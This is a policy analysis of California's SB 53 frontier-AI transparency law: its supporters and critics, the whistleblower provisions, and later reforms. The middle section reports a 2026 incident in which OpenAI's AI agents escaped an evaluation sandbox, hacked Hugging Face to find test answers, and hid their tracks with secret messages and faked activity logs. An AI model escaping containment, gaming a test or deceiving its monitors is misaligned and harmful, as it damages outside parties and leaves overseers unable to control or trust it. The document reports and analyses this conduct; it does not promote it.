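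The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that wants much stronger limits on AI, also welcomed the law. Michael Kleinman, its head of US policy, called the signing "a landmark moment" but added that "more work remains". He went too far in comparing the new rules to the safeguards for medicines and aircraft, because those products need official approval before anyone can sell them. His colleague Alexandra Tsalidis was more critical in the Public Press, saying that the theft of a model's weights should be "a huge, huge red flag for authorities", even if no one had been hurt yet.

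The Assembly committee's list of supporters includes other groups worried about human extinction, such as the Existential Risk Observatory and the AI Futures Project. But the committee cautioned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments. The list is therefore good evidence of support for the bill in general, but weaker evidence of support for the final text.

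Several people who counted the law as progress also pointed out its limits. The Center for AI Safety called it the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047, but said it would be the first state law on catastrophic risk if Newsom signed it. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, called it "a step forward" but wanted stronger minimum standards and technically sound outside evaluations. He also thought the fines were weak, even compared with the EU's.

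The most detailed criticism came in November from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that called the law a good first step but "woefully inadequate as a federal framework". It objected that the law had no outside checks and set no minimum standard for companies' commitments. A company could announce that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risk, and SB 53 would not require it to act if it discovered such a risk in a model already in use. Wiener had conceded much of this on the podcast. A company that had decided to "blow it off" would have to say so publicly, and he expected the embarrassment to deter nearly all companies. Embarrassment may deter companies that sell to cautious businesses, but it is less likely to deter one that takes pride in ignoring safety advocates.

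The group's remaining objections applied more to a federal version of the law than to California's. California passes hundreds of bills a year and can fix an outdated definition, while Congress may take years to act even when its members agree. A federal version would therefore need an agency that could update the rules and act in an emergency. The group also quoted Newsom as saying that the law "does a little, not enough."

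Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) judged the law insufficient for California too. It drew a comparison with nuclear power, where governments added inspections and verification to physical containment. Disclosure alone seems a strangely mild response to a risk that the statute itself calls catastrophic.

### The whistleblower complaint

The loudest complaint about the late amendments was that they narrowed protection for employees who report dangers. The San Francisco Public Press argued that the amended protection looked broad but covered few people. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers, called the narrowing "concerning". Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, another early supporter of the bill, had expected standard protections and was disappointed.

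Part of the newspaper's case is wrong. It says that SB 53 protects employees only if the problem has already caused injury or death, if they correctly predict a catastrophe, or if they report a violation of the law. This confuses the statute's rule on who is protected with its rule on what they may report. The list of critical safety incidents, most of which involve actual harm, determines which employees are protected. Those employees may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and they need only "reasonable cause" to believe it exists. So Wiener was right to tell the reporters that the law protects warnings made before any harm occurs. Rosenberg's remark that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" also overstates the problem, though the standard is high. A safety researcher who feared that a model would kill ten people would not have this protection unless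 the company had also broken the law.

The rest of the criticism holds up. Federal laws for aviation, cars and railways protect contractors as well as employees, and cover ordinary safety hazards. Those laws also undercut Wiener's claim that it was a "very bold new step" to protect people who report dangers that break no law. The Public Press reports that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, so their exclusion from SB 53's protections matters a good deal. The newspaper also pointed to a threat that SB 53 doesn't mention. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a US Senate committee in 2024 that departing staff stood to lose all their equity in the company if they refused to sign a promise not to criticize it.

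Encode's Sunny Gandhi gave the sponsors' reply, which was about protecting trade secrets. The Center for AI Safety instead cited California's general whistleblower law, which would cover any engineer who learns that the company has broken its own framework but doesn't help when the framework requires too little for the company to break it.

### First step or substitute?

Some people liked the law because it was so limited. Reason Foundation argued that disclosure leaves companies free to experiment and gives legislators the facts they need before they write stricter rules. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser and a prominent critic of SB 1047, was more guarded, telling Transformer that mandatory disclosures about biological risks would not make the average American trust AI companies, but "that doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing."

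Both views fit the idea of SB 53 as a first step, which most of the advocates shared. A weak law is likely to make a stronger one easier to pass. Companies must now publish frameworks, and a later bill could build on this by requiring audits of them. Courts might also use the frameworks, even if the Legislature does nothing more. Transformer suggested that they could help a judge or jury decide what counts as reasonable care when someone sues over harm from a model. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it did not mention audits, but it named three things to build on: a better way to decide which models to cover, more detail about companies' tests and safeguards, and a regulator able to update the rules.

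But in late 2025 nobody in Sacramento seemed in a hurry to build on SB 53. On 10 November Wiener, who had just announced a run for Congress, said he had no plans to update it. The promised evidence would also be slow to arrive, since Cal OES's first summary of incidents was not due until 2027. The law defined incidents so narrowly that the summary might contain almost nothing, and legislators could mistake that for good news.

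The opposite worry is that a weak law uses up the political will for a stronger one. Rosenberg came close to this when she said that if SB 53 were the only AI safety law California ever passed, it would be "nowhere near good enough". The best evidence comes from New York, where legislators had passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, which would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. OpenAI and Leading the Future, a political group funded by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to align it with SB 53. Hochul then proposed replacing the whole text with language copied almost word for word from California's law. Within three months, some of the companies that had resisted regulation in California were using SB 53 to argue against a stronger law elsewhere. The New York sponsors pushed back and, according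 to the Public Press, kept tougher provisions on accountability and liability.

In California, the worry depends on what else could have passed. Newsom had already vetoed the stronger SB 1047, so rejecting SB 53 in September 2025 would most likely have left the state with no AI safety law. A version requiring audits from 2030 might have been possible, but the Legislature removed that requirement before the bill reached him. Reason Foundation, which did not want stricter rules, thought a weak law might add to the pressure for them. It warned that legislators might reach for "heavier tools" if companies' reports became routine paperwork.

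## What happened when the law was tested in 2026?

Pressure for stronger regulation came within a year, mainly because of a security incident rather than dull paperwork. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks without step-by-step supervision, had escaped from a test and broken into another company's systems. State officials concluded that SB 53 had not required OpenAI to report the incident. By November, Newsom was promoting much of what he had vetoed in SB 1047 in 2024, along with some measures that went further.

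### The attack on Hugging Face

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, it switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and relied on an isolated test environment to contain them. The models got onto the internet anyway. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and data, because they had reasoned that it might be storing the answers to the test. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack anyone outside it.

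About 700 agents joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut it down and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own testing. OpenAI came forward on 21 July, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

Most of what the public knows about the attack comes from those two companies and from outside investigators OpenAI chose to let in. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, reported in late August that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. But according to Mission Local, OpenAI limited the investigators to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators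 also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. The public therefore learned a good deal about what the agents did but very little about what OpenAI's managers knew at the time, which a regulator would also want to know.

### Why SB 53 did not require a report

On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. That seems clear for most of the law's definition of a critical safety incident. A loss of control counts only if it causes "death or bodily injury", and neither was reported. The attack resembled a catastrophic risk in that models carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but nothing suggests that it came close to the casualties or damage the definition requires.

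The clause on deception is much harder to dismiss. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Faking activity logs looks very much like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring. The statute exempts only tests designed to provoke that sort of deception, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill. KQED therefore read the exemption too broadly when it wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

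So the case for a report probably depends on whether the agents' behavior showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Hundreds of agents attacked an outside company together while hiding their tracks, which seems like decent evidence that it did. Still, "materially" is vague, and an official could reasonably answer that stealing test answers falls far short of killing 50 people.

Snow testified before METR and Redwood published their findings, which might have excused a quick judgment. But Cal OES later defended the law's narrowness to Mission Local, saying the state had not meant companies to report "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". That defense is weaker when the company's own models carried out the attack than it would be if a thief had stolen OpenAI's payroll records.

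Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, responded to the critics by pointing out that he had signed SB 53 and saying that it "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs." This is only partly true, since the yearly recommendations the law provides for do not cover the list of reportable incidents, which only the Legislature can change.

### Compliance and the state's lawsuit

At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." She also called it "no secret" that none of the frontier companies had met the law's thresholds for an incident report when it passed. If so, legislators had adopted a reporting rule that they expected to produce no reports at first, and they could not tell from a lack of reports to Cal OES whether companies were obeying it.

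Her remark shows how little even the chair of the responsible committee could find out, though it is not evidence that any company broke the law. The confidential summaries of risk from internal use matter most here, because OpenAI was testing an unreleased model internally. If OpenAI had assessed the catastrophic risk from that use, it should have sent Cal OES a summary, but the public has no way to check whether it did.

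The state's biggest legal action over the attack has relied on older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September and sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. According to Lecher (2026) in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, Bonta argues that the company violated the state's Unfair Competition Law by running dangerous models in a flawed test environment, and that its conduct was a public nuisance. The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites those two grounds but not SB 53. SB 53 could still come into the case, because the competition law forbids "unlawful" business practices, which can include breaches of other statutes.

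The older laws have an obvious practical advantage. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change how it works and give up profits from its risky practices, but under SB 53 he could get only a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Yet he also claims that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards, which is close to what SB 53 forbids. SB 53 would apply directly if those policies were part of OpenAI's published frontier AI framework, or if the misleading statements concerned catastrophic risk.

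The complaint also suggests how much the law's narrow definition leaves out. According to Bonta, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He says the company answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages that described some of the incidents in general terms. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit singled out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep working with Bonta's office. Even so, a state with a broader reporting rule would not have needed subpoenas to learn how often such incidents were happening.

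Anthropic and Meta also disclosed cases in which their systems had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website, which OpenAI had not disclosed. Mission Local reports that SB 53 covered none of these cases.

### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

Scott Wiener thinks SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, would have done better. He told Mission Local that it would have covered the attack, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". He is probably right about reporting, because SB 1047 did not require anyone to have been hurt. It defined a safety incident as one that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm in one of several ways. These included a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested and a critical failure of the developer's technical controls. The escape fits both descriptions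 well.

SB 1047 required only that the incident had raised the risk of critical harm, which for a cyberattack meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. OpenAI's lawyers could still have argued that it had not, because Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure like a power grid and the agents were looking for test answers. But with hundreds of uncontrolled agents holding stolen credentials, the increased risk would have been fairly easy to show. SB 53's clause on deception contains a similar test, but it applies only if a model deceived its developer.

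A report would not have made much difference in this case. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident after they learned of it or had good reason to believe it had happened. OpenAI says it found out from Hugging Face, and it went public soon afterwards, so the attorney general might have gained a few days. If OpenAI should have recognized the warning signs earlier, as Bonta alleges, the deadline could have passed before the attack began. Reporting would have helped more with the incidents that stayed secret for months.

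It is much less certain that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. Its yearly audits were due to start in 2026, so an auditor might not have finished the first one by July. An audit would have checked whether OpenAI was following the bill's rules and its own safety protocol, but it might not have exposed a weak test environment. The bill's ban on using unreasonably dangerous models in-house would not have helped, because it exempted evaluations, and this was an evaluation. The bill also required companies to be able to shut their models down, but that ability is of little use to a company that doesn't know its model has escaped.

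Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, more modestly told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have let work begin on "things like setting up mandatory audits". A former OpenAI employee estimated that the bill would have sped up state policy by about two years. That seems about right for audits, since SB 1047 would have required them from 2026 and California is unlikely to require them before 2028.

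### Other states, Congress and the researchers

*Regulating the Frontier*, published in October 2026 by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, describes how New York and Illinois have also enacted laws built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That is a good argument against writing detailed safety standards into a statute, but SB 53's list of reportable incidents is itself a prescriptive rule, and it was out of date within seven months.

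*Trust but Verify*, a long Carnegie Endowment study of how to put SB 53 into practice, came out on 10 November. Several of its authors were judging their own idea. Scott Singer, the lead writer, was one of the main writers of the June 2025 report, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was one of its three leaders. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, which the law regulates, and another author now works at Cal OES, which receives the companies' reports. They nevertheless called SB 53 a critical first step that "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They wanted California to improve outside evaluation, make sure the government hears about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

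Singer and colleagues also describe "trust but verify" as an approach that empowers government bodies to check companies' claims. That description fits the 2025 report better than the statute, which provides for neither inspectors nor auditors. So far, the state has trusted the companies' claims and done little to check them.

In November 2025, federal politicians tried again to stop states from acting, through a provision in the annual defense bill that would have preempted state laws on the risks of AI. Bonta joined a bipartisan coalition of 36 attorneys general who opposed it, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). SB 53 took effect on schedule five weeks later.

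Even after the summer's attacks, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two California members of Congress who had urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, told Mission Local that they had no regrets. Khanna said regulation belonged at the federal level. A national law would cover more companies and spare them from having to follow differing state rules. But two years after the veto, the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI, so without state rules there would, in practice, have been none.

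### Newsom returns to what he vetoed

OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047, but after the attack they publicly called on the state to strengthen SB 53. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking for slower development, and on 3 September Wiener and other lawmakers made a similar call. In 2024, eight members of Congress had told Newsom that the risks were hypothetical, but by September 2026 that had become harder to argue.

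In early September Newsom signed two laws on outside assessment of AI. SB 813 creates a system for certifying independent verification organizations, expert bodies that can assess AI systems for safety risks. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence and honesty. Neither law restored the yearly audits that legislators had cut from SB 53, and using a verification organization is voluntary. But the laws begin to address an objection commenters raised with the working group in 2025, that the auditing profession was too immature to rely on.

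On 18 September he went further. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* told the Government Operations Agency to publish its criteria for verification organizations by 1 May 2027 and to have the auditor registry ready by 1 December 2027. It also gave the agency two months to consult experts on four possible changes to state law:

- placing verification organizations inside the labs of all large frontier developers to carry out regular audits
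- having outsiders verify companies' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments
- requiring a kill switch for frontier models, with continuing outside checks that it works
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include losses of control like the recent ones

The last item amounts to an admission that the existing definition was too narrow, despite what Newsom's office had told reporters. Kuang (2026) noted in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed. But he imposed none of them and asked only whether such changes were technically feasible and likely to work.

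Newsom's four advisers gave their answers on 18 November. They were Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins, Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study, Rob Reich of Stanford, and Jason Goldman, a former White House official. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), their report recommends that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline safety standards. Independent bodies would test models during training, development and deployment. State standards would end the central feature of SB 53, which lets each company decide how safe its models must be.

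The report also proposes requiring companies to show that they can shut down their models, and letting the state order a shutdown in an emergency. SB 1047 had required only that developers be able to shut down their models. The state could use this power if a company refused to contain a dangerous system, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Companies would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of SB 53's 15 days. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors, whom the September 2025 amendments had removed, and to former employees.

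Other proposals went well beyond the debate over SB 1047. Under these proposals, California could limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research, which would give the state some idea of how close they were to recursive self-improvement.

The report's auditing proposals don't settle who would choose and pay the auditors, which is an important gap. The report suggests licensing auditors and asks the state to consider assigning them to companies, but it leaves the decision to the Legislature, as the lawyer Charlie Bullock pointed out in a collection of reactions that Newsom's office published. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, because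 they want the companies to keep working with them. If companies choose their own auditors, the audits could end up only slightly more independent than the METR and Redwood investigation.

Newsom's office picked favorable reactions, so the collection is poor evidence of how much support the plan has, but its details are more useful. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes audits of frontier AI, welcomed a proposal to count a company as a large frontier developer if it spends heavily on AI research, regardless of its revenue. Under SB 53, a well-funded startup with low revenue could build a very powerful model and have only the law's basic duties. The proposal would close that gap. AVERI also urged Newsom to call a special session instead of waiting for the Legislature to return.

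Newsom leaves office in January, so he will not have to sign or veto the bills that follow from his experts' advice. He is also widely expected to run for president, and he promoted the plan on a visit to Washington. It is therefore hard to know how he would have treated the same proposals if the Legislature had sent them to him. His September announcement, *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026), had already asked Congress to adopt California's framework, or at least to treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling".

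The decision now belongs to his successor, Xavier Becerra, who has promised to build on the report. He said he would "move quickly with the Legislature" to pass safety standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". He added that companies "do not get to grade their own safety". Bauer-Kahan's committee made nearly the same comparison when it added audits to SB 53 in 2025. Becerra's pledge covers most of the report but does not mention limits on self-improvement.

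Legislators introduced AI bills on 7 December, the first day they could propose new ones. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, safety standards and emergency shutdown plans. One bill, from Bonta and state senator Josh Becker, would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving labs could devote to self-improvement, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Those labs would also have to produce monthly safety reports for outsiders to verify. Cal OES, which in August lacked the power even to add an item to its list of reportable incidents, would adjust the limits every three months.
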